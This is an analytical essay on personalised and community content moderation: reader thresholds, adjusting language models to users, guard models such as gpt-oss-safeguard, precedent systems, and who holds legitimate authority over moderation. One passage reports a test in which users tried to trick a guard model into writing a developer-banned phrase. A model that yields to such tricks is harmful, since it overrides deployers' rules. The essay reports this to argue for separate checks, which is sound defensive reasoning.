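This also explains why the best threshold for 21.6% of participants was zero, which hides every comment. Someone who objects to only one comment out of 20 gets a threshold of zero if that comment has the lowest score, because any higher threshold misses it and has an F1 of 0. The result therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of people want to see no comments. A cost rule would show this person all 20 comments unless seeing the unwanted one were more than 19 times as bad as losing a wanted one.

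The figures also come from comments that the researchers chose because people were likely to disagree about them, so a common threshold would do better on an ordinary site, where most comments bother nobody. The researchers don't describe testing the personal thresholds on new comments, and a threshold chosen to fit 20 answers will usually fit the next 20 less well. The study is good evidence that people's preferences vary widely within demographic groups, but we can't use it to estimate how much a slider would improve a real reader's page.

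### Adjusting a language model to its user

A language model writes new text for each user, so a personal setting can change the answer itself. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, compared seven ways of doing this without retraining the model. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated models' answers from 0 to 100, and gave each user a sensitivity score for six categories, including insults, profanity and threats. If a user rated an answer *r*, its weight was *d* = 1 − *r*/100, and the user's sensitivity in a category was

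*s* = Σ *dτ* / Σ *d*,

where *τ* is Perspective's score for the answer in that category. Answers the user disliked therefore count most.

The researchers measured how far each new answer's toxicity scores were from those of the answer the user had liked best. They also checked whether the improvement was concentrated in the categories that user was most sensitive to.

| Method | Reduction in distance | Aimed at the user's own sensitivities |
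|---|---|---|
| Add instructions and examples to the prompt | 47.4% | Near chance |
| Shift the model's internal activations | 34.6% | Yes |
| Steer each token with a toxicity classifier | 33.6% | Yes |
| Write several answers and pick the closest | 31.2% | Yes |
| Contrast a desirable style with a toxic one | 28.9% | Near chance |
| Pick the closest, allowing for related categories | 28.5% | Yes |
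| Have another model rewrite the prompt | 28.4% | Near chance |

The most successful method mostly made answers milder for everyone, and it did worst on a general knowledge test. A company that looked only at the first column would think it had personalised its model when it had largely lowered one shared threshold. Averages also hid differences between groups. Rewriting the prompt moved answers further from the preferences of mixed-race users, although the groups differ in size and the result is uncertain.

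The sensitivity scores are doubtful because they depend on which answers each user happened to see. A user who saw only mild answers, with insult scores near 0.05, and disliked them all gets a sensitivity score of 0.05. Another who saw answers near 0.4 and slightly disliked them gets 0.4, although the first user may be more sensitive. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that the profiles may reflect exposure or the classifier's biases, and nobody asked the users whether their profiles were right. The experiment also covered only 200 prompts and one fairly small model.

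The adjustment can also change the substance of an answer as well as its tone, as one of their examples shows. A user with a high score for identity attacks asked whether Islam is a peaceful religion. The unadjusted model emphasised conquest and conflict, and the adjusted one emphasised compassion and tolerance. The adjusted answer may be better, but unlike a reader who chooses to hide a comment, the user may not know that the software inferred a preference and changed the answer to fit it.

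### Changing a post instead of hiding it

Hiding a whole post can remove something the reader values. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) interviewed 12 people who found ordinary content distressing because of a phobia, a trauma or another experience. One of them, who had an eating disorder, wanted to see friends gathering at restaurants but couldn't bear pictures of the food. Blocking the friends or the restaurants would have hidden the gatherings too.

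The researchers built DIY-MOD, a browser extension for Reddit that alters the distressing part of a post and leaves the rest. A user describes in ordinary words what they want to avoid and sets how distressing it is, whether the filter covers text or images, and whether the filter lasts a day, a week or indefinitely. A language model shortlists up to three changes that might suit the user, such as blurring part of an image, painting over it or rewriting a sentence. The system makes each change, and a model scores the results and picks one. A label marks every altered post, and the user can click to see the original, which sits behind a warning.

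Fifteen people tried the tool for about an hour each and generally felt more in control. In a second study, 12 of them compared pairs of altered posts. They preferred the system's first choice to a close alternative 79% of the time for text and 63% for images, where guessing would give 50%. Blurring sometimes backfired by making people curious about what was underneath. The sessions were short and involved few people, some of whom never saw a post that matched their filters, so we don't know whether the tool would help over months or encourage unhealthy avoidance.

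For the election comment, the extension could put a warning over the text or rewrite it as "I think voting for them is a mistake." The rewrite removes the insult, but it also makes the author seem more polite than they were, and anyone who replies to it is answering words the author didn't write. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh ask how authors would feel about this but don't answer the question. A warning avoids the problem because it hides the author's words without replacing them.

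### Who wants these controls

Americans are about evenly divided on personal settings for hate speech. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a representative survey in which 52.4% preferred such a setting to the platform's own moderation. *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?* (Jhaver and Zhang, 2023) surveyed 984 American adults and found that supporters of free speech were more likely to favour personal settings, while people who thought the content harmed others were less likely to. Their concern is reasonable, because a personal setting doesn't protect other people.

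In Kumar and colleagues' study, when participants didn't want to see a comment, 70% of the time they also thought it shouldn't be allowed online. A slider only partly satisfies people who want a comment removed, because it hides the comment only from them.

By 2023, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Twitter all offered word filters and sensitivity settings. Intel's Bleep, a 2021 tool for filtering voice chat in games, went further by giving users sliders for categories such as misogyny and aggression. Some players welcomed it as a way to silence abuse. Others found it grotesque to present racism as something to turn up or down, or asked why the targets of abuse should have to filter it.

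To see how people handle such tools, Jhaver and colleagues built a simulated feed and had 24 social media users try a word filter, an on-off switch and two kinds of slider. One slider removed the most toxic comments first, as a threshold does. The other removed toxic comments at random, and its setting determined how many.

Participants understood the word filter but disliked having to think of every offensive word, and one disliked having to type a slur. They found the sliders harder to interpret, and one man couldn't see why the software ranked one insult as worse than another. The feed contained only comments on which earlier raters had closely agreed, so sliders would probably be more confusing for comments that divide raters, like the election comment. Sample comments for each level helped, but they also showed people the kind of comment they were trying to avoid.

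Many of the interviewees chose light filtering or none. They worried about missing something important or living in an echo chamber, and a woman who had received rape threats wanted to see threats in case the danger was real. Others didn't want the work of setting a filter, including one who said of social media that "this is supposed to be fun!"

People who have suffered more abuse may be more willing to adjust the settings themselves. *Take the Power Back* (Luther, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech. It asked them three times what controls they would want on Instagram, showing them the group's earlier answers. By the last round, all 40 considered controls important for comments, and 87.5% considered them important for the home feed. Some thought separate settings for particular posts or senders would be too complicated.

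For comments, the activists most wanted to choose whether the software removes detected hate speech, blurs it, puts a warning over it or saves it for later. They also wanted to be able to reverse a filtering decision. For the home feed, they most wanted software that distinguishes hate from posts that criticise it. No threshold can do that if the judge gives both the same score. The activists were imagining an ideal tool and were told not to worry about feasibility, so Luther and colleagues' results show what they wanted, not what they would use.

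### Defaults for people who never choose

A reader who never opens the settings gets whatever threshold the site chose. Suppose the costs for the election comment are still *A* = 5 and *B* = 1. If a fraction *a* of objectors would hide the comment for themselves and a fraction *b* of the others would bring it back, a default that shows it costs (1 − *a*)*Ap* per reader, and a default that hides it costs (1 − *b*)*B*(1 − *p*). The best default threshold is therefore

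*t* = (1 − *b*)*B* / ((1 − *a*)*A* + (1 − *b*)*B*).

If both groups are equally likely to change the setting, personal settings reduce the total harm, but the threshold *t* stays at 0.167 and the default should still hide the comment. If 60% of objectors would change the setting and nobody else would, *t* rises to 0.333 and the default should show the comment.

We might expect some difference of this kind, because readers who see an insult know there is something to hide but may not know that anything is missing if they never saw it. But we can't assume that the people who need protection will find the setting. Jhaver (2024), in *Personal Moderation Configurations on Facebook*, surveyed 1,061 people and found that those with more fear of missing out, or more signs of social media addiction, were less likely to use the tools. People whose friends used or approved of the tools were more likely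 to use them. The survey can't establish causes, but it suggests that some of the heaviest users rely on the default.

Some of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed said that children and people with little technical skill may be unable to configure anything, and wanted platforms to make the default safe for them. A site could also show new readers examples and ask them to choose a threshold before they see any comments. That would leave fewer people on the default, although some would click through without reading.

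### What a setting reveals

A user's filter settings can reveal something they have told nobody, and the more precisely the settings fit their needs, the more they reveal. Suppose 1% of a site's users have an eating disorder, half of them filter out pictures of food, and 0.5% of everyone else does so too. Someone who uses the filter then has about a 50% chance of having an eating disorder, compared with 1% for users overall. A general toxicity slider reveals much less because people choose a low threshold for many reasons.

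Some DIY-MOD users were happy to share filters with relatives who had the same phobia, but one feared that "people would judge me based on what filters I set." The extension keeps filters in the browser by default and works without an account, but its server still has to compare posts with the user's filters, using commercial language models. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest moving some of the analysis to the user's device.

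Settings learned from behaviour carry a similar risk that users are less likely to notice. People who type "miscarriage" into a filter know what they have disclosed, but they may not realise that software could draw the same conclusion from how quickly they scroll past pregnancy announcements. A site that learns thresholds this way should at least let readers see, correct and delete what it has inferred.

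### People a setting can't protect

Suppose somebody posts a private person's home address, and a thousand people read it. If the victim hides the post, the other 999 readers can still go to the house. The victim's threshold has no effect on the harm, which comes from what other people do after reading the post. Hiding a threat may even leave its target worse off, as the woman who wanted to see threats understood.

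Personal filters can also weaken the site's moderation, because readers don't report comments they don't see. Suppose 300 readers would object to a comment, and a tenth of those who see it would report it. Moderators would receive 30 reports if all 300 saw the comment, but only about five if 250 of them had filtered it out. Three of Jhaver and colleagues' interviewees wanted to keep seeing offensive posts partly so that they could flag them for everyone's sake. A site that offers personal thresholds therefore shouldn't treat a fall in reports as evidence that its comments have improved.

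The public seems to accept that some decisions shouldn't be left to individual users. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most respondents, including those in the United States, want platforms to restrict physical threats and defamation. The interviewees agreed that calls to violence should be removed for everyone. They also wanted to prevent personal filters from hiding news of a missing child or important health information.

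A reader can fairly set the threshold alone if the setting changes only what they see and a mistake would hurt nobody else. Swearing, spoilers, pictures of spiders and most insults to large groups of voters meet both conditions. The election comment does too if its main harm is the annoyance of reading it, but not if it is part of a campaign to frighten those voters away from the discussion. The objection share doesn't show which case applies, so the site has to judge that itself. The site may also need a floor, a restriction that no personal setting can switch off.

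Filters on comments under a person's own posts are a harder case. Of the activists in Germany, 92.5% considered such controls important, and some wanted to approve each comment before it appeared. An author who does this chooses what every other reader sees. That may be reasonable for someone facing abuse, but it also lets a politician remove criticism.

With a language model, whether the user should set the threshold depends on who will read the answer. A user can decide whether the model swears at them, jokes about death or criticises their writing bluntly. If they ask for the election comment to post it, their tolerance for insults doesn't determine whether the model should write it, because the voters it insults will read it.

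## Letting communities and deployers set the rules

A site can also let each community it hosts set the rules for its own space. A community's rule applies to everyone who posts there, so it can protect more people than a personal setting, which protects only the reader who chose it. Deployers of language models similarly decide what a homework helper or a legal assistant may discuss. Communities and deployers can adapt an automated judge to their standards by choosing a threshold, writing a policy for it to apply, or giving it past decisions to follow.

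### A threshold chosen by an administrator

Discourse, a company that makes forum software, has a plugin that sends posts to Perspective and compares the toxicity scores with thresholds that the forum's administrator sets. The plugin's guide suggests a threshold of about 0.85 for warning authors before they submit a post, and 0.9 for flagging a published post to moderators. Administrators can also switch to a severe toxicity model that reacts less to friendly swearing, with a threshold as low as 0.7. The plugin doesn't remove posts itself. With an accurate score of 0.3, the election comment would get neither a warning nor a flag.

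A forum that can only allow or flag a post should flag it once *p* exceeds *H*/*A*, the lower edge of the review band. If Perspective's scores were objection shares, a threshold of 0.9 would mean that one review is nine-tenths as bad as leaving up an unacceptable post, which few forums would accept.

Companies use Amazon's Bedrock service to build products on language models. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, Bedrock's content filters rate hate, violence, insults, sexual content and misconduct at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The rating measures how severe the content is, not how certain the model is, and the filters block nothing until the deployer chooses a threshold.

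A deployer therefore can't put a severity of 0.4 into the cost formula as if it meant that 40% of users object. It could instead ask its own users to rate sample texts at each level. If 10% object to insults at 0.2 and 25% object at 0.4, a deployer with costs of 5 and 1 should block insults at 0.4 and above. The deployer of a game for adults might find that only 12% object at 0.4 and 30% at 0.6, and so block at 0.6 and above.

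Neither the Discourse guide nor the AWS definitions report how well the scores match any community's rules. A threshold also can't enforce a rule about something the score doesn't measure. For example, a toxicity score doesn't help a gaming forum ban advice on cheating. With Perspective due to close, a reply on Discourse's forum recommends language models partly because they can adapt to each community.

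### A policy for the judge to apply

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that applies whatever policy a developer writes. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a policy and a text, and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. The developer decides what to do with the conclusion. An ordinary classifier learns only from examples that people labelled under a policy, so a new policy requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum can add a rule about cheating by editing its written policy.

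OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which models received several policies at once. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b labelled a text correctly under every policy 46.3% of the time, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking and 52.2% for OpenAI's internal tool. Because a single mistake made the whole answer wrong, the model may be fairly accurate on each policy. If there were five policies and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each, but OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used.

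OpenAI also warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can perform worse than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels, and that it needs too much time and computing power to easily check everything on a large platform. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose what its internal tool examines.

In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test with 1,000 machine-written conversations between users and chatbots. Each conversation came with three policies, and the model had to list every rule that the conversation broke. The first policy had about 16 separate rules. The second added exceptions that waive a rule and conditions that tighten one, for a total of about 29. The third expressed such rules in an invented vocabulary, so that models couldn't rely on their safety training. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

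| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

gpt-oss-safeguard almost never listed the broken rules correctly when it had to work out for itself which exceptions applied. The average conversation broke about six rules, and a site that only needs to know whether a post breaks any rule could tolerate some errors in the list. The model did much better when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context. Communities can do the same by writing each exception into the rule it changes. *AdaGuard* (2026), a newer judge of this type, also instructs its model to check a text against each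 numbered policy separately.

A common mistake was to match words without checking who said them or why. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated the chatbot as endorsing a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied.

### Why people still disagree about a written rule

Suppose a forum bans personal attacks. Some of its moderators will think the election comment attacks every reader who votes for the party, and others that it attacks nobody in particular. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) defines a policy's ambiguity as this kind of disagreement among diverse people over which concrete actions comply with it.

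More detailed rules reduce the problem. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) used a model to audit about 37,000 items from r/AskReddit, a large Reddit forum whose moderators have refined their rules for more than a decade. Ambiguity was 18.2% with only the titles of the rules, 8.8% when the researchers added descriptions, and 7.4% with the most detailed text. These figures come from a model's assessment, so people might disagree about more cases. Many forums have much vaguer rules, such as "don't be a dick," which is quoted in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet* (2026).

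Moderators do reverse each other in practice. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) examined 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits, Reddit's separately moderated forums. They found that 13.5% of the actions were part of disputes, in which different moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. They report this as one case in seven, but each disputed case involves at least two actions, so at most about 8% of comments were in dispute. The logs also don't capture disagreement over comments that only one moderator handled, and earlier audits that compared pairs of Reddit moderators found more disagreement.

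Even if ten moderators would split six to four over the election comment, a judge that reads the policy returns one answer with a fluent explanation. The forum gains consistency but loses any sign that four moderators would have decided differently. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that this moves the power to settle a word's meaning from publicly accountable people to those who design and deploy models. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that a model often has to choose one interpretation to be useful.

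A forum could limit the loss by writing down both readings of its rule and running the judge under each. If the answers differ, a moderator decides. Asking the judge the same question several times is a poorer check because it measures how consistent the judge is, not how much people would disagree.

Some benchmarks leave out ambiguous cases, so their scores don't show how a judge handles the cases that divide a community. Zhang and colleagues removed cases that human reviewers found ambiguous, and *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test that uses images and text, dropped cases whose policy questions its experts couldn't resolve. When Alipour and colleagues compared language models with moderators' final decisions, the models did worse on disputed cases than on undisputed ones.

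### Past cases as precedents

A community may find it easier to show its standard through its decisions than to write it down. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) tried to extract hidden moderation criteria from 97 subreddits. A judge that works from past decisions can follow such criteria even if no one states them.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, describe a system of this kind from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. For each new post, the system

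1. extracts the main claim, the topic and any phrases that might affect the decision;
2. converts them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning;
3. finds the 16 most similar past cases;
4. gives one vote to each case that is similar enough, and returns the label with the most votes.

If no past case is similar enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases without retraining the models.

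The company tested the system on posts about antagonism between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A policy change altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. The table gives the average precision over the four levels, and recall followed the same pattern.

| Method | Original policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the policy but no examples | 49.8% | 45.9% |
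| Language model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% | 65.1% |
| Trained model that also retrieves past cases | 79.5% | 66.0% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 82.9% |

Precedents clearly beat a written policy here, but the test conditions favored them. The library held 40,000 cases from the same source as the test posts. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of those cases needed new labels, so the method still took a lot of human work even without retraining. A small forum might have only a few hundred past decisions. The test also used only one company's policy, so it doesn't show how well the method would follow the rules of many communities.

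Precedents can hide disagreement too. If nine cases similar to the election comment stayed up and seven came down, the system allows the comment, just as it would if all 16 had stayed up. Lu and colleagues' system sends a post to a reviewer only if no case matches or the vote is still tied after comparing similarity. A forum that wants people to decide contested cases could send reviewers every post with a close vote.

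### Floors, community rules and personal settings

The law and the platform usually set minimum restrictions that apply everywhere, a community adds its own, and each reader can filter what remains. If the platform, community and reader all applied thresholds to the same score, the lowest threshold would decide what the reader sees. With a platform threshold of 0.8, a community threshold of 0.5 and a personal threshold of 0.25, the election comment stays up in the community but is hidden from that reader. Raising the personal threshold to 0.9 wouldn't restore anything the community had removed.

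Floors usually need their own checks, because a general objection share could miss a post that reveals someone's address but offends few readers. A platform also has to distinguish floors from defaults, which communities may loosen as well as tighten. Blasting News' *OpenAI lancia strumenti open source per la sicurezza AI dei giovani* (2026) reports that OpenAI has released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described as a shared safety "floor". These policies work more like defaults, because developers can leave them out.

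For a language model, the layers are the provider, the developer and the user, and OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to prioritize their instructions in that order. The model doesn't always follow this order. In a chat test where users tried to trick it into writing a phrase the developer had banned, the larger version scored 0.79 out of 1. OpenAI doesn't recommend the model for chat, and the test didn't involve classifying posts, but a platform would be unwise to enforce a floor only through instructions. A separate check that runs before the community's policy is safer because the policy's wording can't switch it off.

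### Labelling services and shared blocklists

The social network Bluesky lets independent groups run labelling services, which attach labels such as "rude" to posts or accounts. Users choose which services to follow and whether each label hides a post, adds a warning or has no effect. Bluesky's own moderation still applies in its app.

Two services may use the same label differently. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), human moderators agreed with one another 83% to 92% of the time on whether posts were rude. Language models agreed with Bluesky's moderation service about as often (84% to 91%). A user who switches services may therefore see different posts hidden even with the same settings.

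Mastodon is software for running separate servers that exchange posts. Each server's administrators make their own rules, and no central platform sets minimum rules for all of them. Administrators can't delete a post on another server, but they can block that server entirely, and many copy shared lists of servers to block.

Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, analysed five widely used lists and interviewed 12 Mastodon moderators. The lists differed greatly in their aims, criteria and transparency about decisions. Some required broad agreement among servers, while others relied on the severity of the behaviour or manual selection. Moderators valued the protection but worried about blocking servers by mistake. Suggested improvements included category filters and collective voting on entries.

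A mistaken block affects everyone on the server. If ten of a server's 1,000 users harass people, blocking the server also cuts off the other 990. If the most popular servers block it, those 990 users can be separated from much of the network.

As with panels of moderators, requiring agreement helps only if administrators judge independently. If each of five servers has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a harmless server, a shared blocklist that requires three of them to agree has about a 0.9% chance of wrongly including it. If the other four copy the first, that chance rises to 10%.

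### The election comment in two communities

Suppose the election comment appears in a debate forum and then in a support group for people with anxiety. The debate forum considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so it sets *A* = 1 and *B* = 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5. The support group sets *A* = 9 and *B* = 1 because an insult could drive a vulnerable member away, so its threshold is 0.1. If 30% of members object in each place, the debate forum allows the comment and the support group blocks it.

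Suppose the debate forum has 1,000 readers and the support group has 100. The readers' total loss depends on which group's decision applies to the shared copy.

| Rule for shared posts | Debate forum | Support group | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original community's decision applies everywhere | 300 | 270 | 570 |
| Each community decides for itself | 300 | 70 | 370 |
| The strictest decision applies everywhere | 700 | 70 | 770 |

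Letting each community decide works best here because the harm comes from reading the comment, but it works badly when the harm comes from sharing a comment outside the community. If somebody copies a support group member's account of a panic attack into the debate forum, the forum's members may see nothing wrong with it, but the person who wrote it loses their privacy. The support group therefore needs some control over whether its posts are shared elsewhere, which its own threshold can't provide.

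A member of the support group might also quote the comment and add, "My brother sent me this, and I can't stop thinking about it." A threshold on the whole text could still block the post. A written policy could make an exception for people who quote insults to ask for help, though quotation was one source of GPT-5.5's errors. Precedents would work if the group had allowed similar posts before.

### The case for and against local rules

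The best argument for local rules is that members know what a comment means in their community. In *Prosocial Media*, Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) also criticise top-down moderation for neglecting marginalised communities and giving control to unaccountable technical elites. The Reddit logs offer some support for relying on people who know the context. In 93% of disputes where a bot acted first and a human acted last, a human's approval directly followed a bot's removal. But communities configure many of these bots themselves, and may use them to hold posts until a moderator can review them. The figure is therefore better evidence for human judgment than for local control.

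Local rules can also reduce the number of people overruled. Suppose 300 of a site's 1,000 readers object to comments like the election comment, and the site allows them. The readers then split into two communities, one with 300 members, of whom 210 object, and one with 700, of whom 90 object. If each follows its majority, the first blocks the comments and overrules the 90 members who don't object, while the second allows them and overrules the 90 who do. The number overruled falls from 300 to 180. If people instead join communities by subject, such as gardening or chess, and 30% of each community objects, every community allows the comments and all 300 objectors are still overruled.

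Even in the better case, 180 people live under a rule they dislike. Weyl and colleagues stress that communities are divided internally because their members also belong to other groups. A forum for a religious minority may protect its members from outsiders while its moderators silence women or dissenters within it. A judge that learns from the forum's past decisions would silence them too.

Defenders of local rules reply that unhappy members can leave. That protects members only if they lose little by leaving. If leaving would be as bad for a member as 50 unwanted decisions, because they would lose friends and years of conversation, they will stay until they expect more than 50 such decisions. Moderators have little reason to listen before then. A patient with a rare disease may have no other group to join.

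A few people can also control a community. In the Reddit study, 783 human moderators took about 2.4 million actions. Moderators who reversed another moderator's action had served 51 days longer, on average, than the moderator they reversed. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues, but it could also reflect rank, if newer moderators hesitate to overrule senior ones. Most of the subreddits covered political or controversial subjects, and all had chosen to publish their logs, so their moderators were probably under closer scrutiny than most.

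The technical design affects how much power those moderators have. A Bluesky user who distrusts a labelling service can drop it and keep the same contacts, but a Mastodon user who dislikes their server's blocklist may have to move to another server, and a shared list could block the new server too.

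## Who has the authority to make these choices

A news publisher has the power to set the threshold for the election comment at 0.167 or 0.5, just as a Mastodon administrator has the power to block another server. But controlling the software doesn't prove that anyone has legitimate authority, which is a justified right to make decisions that bind other people.

### What no dataset can settle

The site has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is (*A* and *B*), whose ratings count towards the objection share *p*, which comments go to a moderator, and which settings readers may change. Evidence helps with all four. A survey can estimate how many readers leave after seeing insults, and an audit can measure how often moderators agree. But neither can measure how much a departing reader matters compared with a silenced author.

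The site could also ask its readers how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose the 30 raters who object to the election comment say that leaving up a bad comment is ten times as bad as removing a good one, while the other 70 say the two mistakes are equally bad. The median ratio is 1, which gives a threshold of 0.5, so the comment stays up. The mean ratio is 3.7, which gives a threshold of about 0.213, so the comment is removed. Somebody still has to decide whom to ask and whether to use the median or the mean.

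Douek's argument that platforms must choose which errors they prefer also leaves open who should do the choosing.

### Consent, fair procedure and good outcomes

Authority may rest on consent, in which case a decision binds people because they agreed to be bound. John Locke thought people could consent tacitly, for instance by living in a country and using its roads. Terms of service rely on a similar idea, since a reader who registers accepts the publisher's rules. David Hume replied that staying is weak evidence of consent when leaving is very hard. He compared such a citizen to a man who wakes up aboard a ship and can leave it only by jumping into the sea. This objection barely applies to a small news site, whose readers can comment elsewhere, but it is stronger for a social network where someone keeps up most of their friendships.

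A second ground for authority is fair procedure. People who lose a vote or a draw may still have reason to accept the result if the procedure gave them the same say as everyone else. The third is good outcomes. Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by judging for themselves. A trained team that removes home addresses could pass this test, because few readers would assess the danger as well as the team does.

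These grounds can lead to different verdicts on the election comment. Suppose every registered reader has accepted terms that let the publisher choose the threshold, and the publisher chooses 0.25. Consent then supports removing the comment, at least as far as registered readers are concerned. If the site instead draws twelve readers at random and follows the majority, the jury votes for removal only about 4% of the time. That procedure is fair, but with the two errors weighted 5 and 1, it nearly always chooses the worse outcome, with a loss of 1.5 instead of 0.7.

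None of the three grounds is enough alone. The voters whom the comment insults may never have registered as readers, so the readers' consent can't justify anything to them. A fair vote can treat the 30% as equals and still overrule them every time. We can't rank outcomes without *A* and *B*, so for contested comments the third ground assumes we have already settled who sets the costs. It works better for home addresses, where almost any plausible costs lead to the same decision.

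### Companies and governments

The publisher pays for the site, can act within minutes, and has a reasonable claim to decide what kind of publication it runs. That claim is strongest where readers have alternatives and much weaker for a company whose network carries a large part of public debate. Weyl and colleagues warn that social media can recreate choke points for speech, which may leave corporate interests with unchecked power. A company that earns money from attention may also set *A* too low, because quarrels keep people on the site.

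*Lecture II* (2024), a lecture on justice in public communication, calls changing that incentive the most promising approach. Platforms would stay in private hands, but their business model would change so that they gain more from governing responsibly. The companies would still make the decisions, so the argument is about outcomes, and readers would have no more say than before.

An elected government can claim to act for people who never joined the site, including the insulted voters, and the electorate can vote that government out. *Lecture II* argues that attempts at platform democracy carry a great risk if they don't directly involve robust democratic institutions such as states, because they may leave power with the platform.

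But politicians have a stake in what people say about politics. If the insulted voters support the governing party, a government that fixes *A* for such insults is protecting its own side. Weyl and colleagues similarly argue that central control over speech gives governments opportunities to suppress dissent.

One way to limit this danger is to keep politicians from making these choices directly. *Lecture II* discusses publicly funded but independent platforms, similar to the BBC. It explains that few exist because private companies tend to make more entertaining media and people join the networks that others already use. A legislature could instead regulate how platforms make and explain their decisions, and let somebody else set the threshold.

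### Affected groups and user communities

The insulted voters bear much of the harm and know things about it that other raters can only guess at. They might know that the same insult has been driving them out of discussions for months. A site that sets *A* without asking them is likely to choose the wrong value.

Being affected gives the insulted voters a stronger claim to be heard than to have a veto. Locke thought people were poor judges in their own cases, and this was one of his main reasons for having governments. The author and the other readers are affected too, so if being affected gives someone a right to decide, they all have it. The site could ask the insulted voters about the harm and have another body weigh their answers against the loss to authors.

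A user community can claim authority because its members live under the rules they make. This is a good reason to let a gardening forum ban political arguments, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether members may insult outsiders, who have no vote. Outvoted members may also find it hard to leave.

### Experts and citizens chosen by lot

Expert bodies claim to judge better than the public. The best-known example is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review contested moderation decisions. According to *Lecture II*, the board tries to base its authority on competence and independence instead of democratic authorisation.

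David Estlund objects to this kind of claim on the grounds that someone may know better than others without having a right to rule them. The objection matters most for values. Experts can estimate how often insults drive readers away, and that estimate should influence *A*, but they have no special knowledge of whether one reader's distress outweighs another person's freedom to speak. The safety experts in DICES may have been better than the crowd at predicting harm, but that wouldn't settle how much harm to accept.

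Choosing a panel at random gives every reader an equal chance of being one of the people who decide. Panel members don't have to campaign for office, and over several days of meetings they can learn more about moderation than most voters will. Cristina Lafont objects that everybody else must then defer blindly to people they didn't choose and can't remove. Even if the panel resembled the public at the start, it may not by the end, because its members may have changed their minds during the discussion while the public hasn't.

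A jury that decides individual comments may also judge similar comments differently. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) point out in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* that the fairness of online juries depends on this consistency. Earlier research suggested that social influence could prevent it, because early exchanges among jurors can lead to different verdicts. A panel that chooses *A* and *B* for a whole year would at least apply the same costs to similar comments, although Lafont's objection would remain.

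### Comparing contractors, algorithms, experts and juries

Researchers have also tested whose decisions people are willing to accept. In 2020, Fan and Zhang proposed digital juries, in which groups of ordinary users rule on moderation cases, and tried one version with blind voting and another with discussion. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) compared such juries with paid contractors, an algorithm and a panel of experts.

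The researchers started with 58 real Facebook posts that might break rules on hate speech, incitement or misinformation. After a preliminary survey of 56 people, they selected nine that divided opinion, although one was included by mistake. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each, one from each of the four processes. For each decision, the post and whether it stayed up or came down were chosen at random.

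Participants answered five questions about each decision, such as whether the process was trustworthy and whether Facebook should keep using it. Each answer scored from 1 to 5, so the total ran from 5 to 25. At the end, participants compared the four processes directly.

| Process | Legitimacy score, relative to the average process | Chose it as most trustworthy | Chose it as most impartial | Chose it as least impartial |
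|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid contractors | +0.09 | 14% | 9% | 46% |
| Algorithm | −0.68 | 30% | 51% | 13% |
| Expert panel | +1.14 | 41% | 28% | 8% |
| Jury of users | −0.55 | 28% | 18% | 36% |

Pan and colleagues had expected juries to do best because they are independent and democratic. Instead, experts scored 1.81 points higher than the algorithm and 1.68 points higher than juries. Experts also scored about one point higher than contractors, but that difference could have been due to chance. Participants worried that jurors would impose their own views (30%) or that nobody would vet them properly (26%). About half chose the algorithm as the most impartial process, but many doubted that it could understand context.

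Agreement with the decision mattered far more than the process. Participants indicated on a five-point scale what should happen to each post. Scores for the most and least welcome decisions differed by about 7.4 points, roughly four times the largest gap between processes. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in scores.

One of the five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the process handled the decision, so some of this link is built into the measure. However, analyzing the five questions separately gave similar results. Using divisive posts probably also strengthened the effect, because people care less about the outcome when a post hardly bothers anyone.

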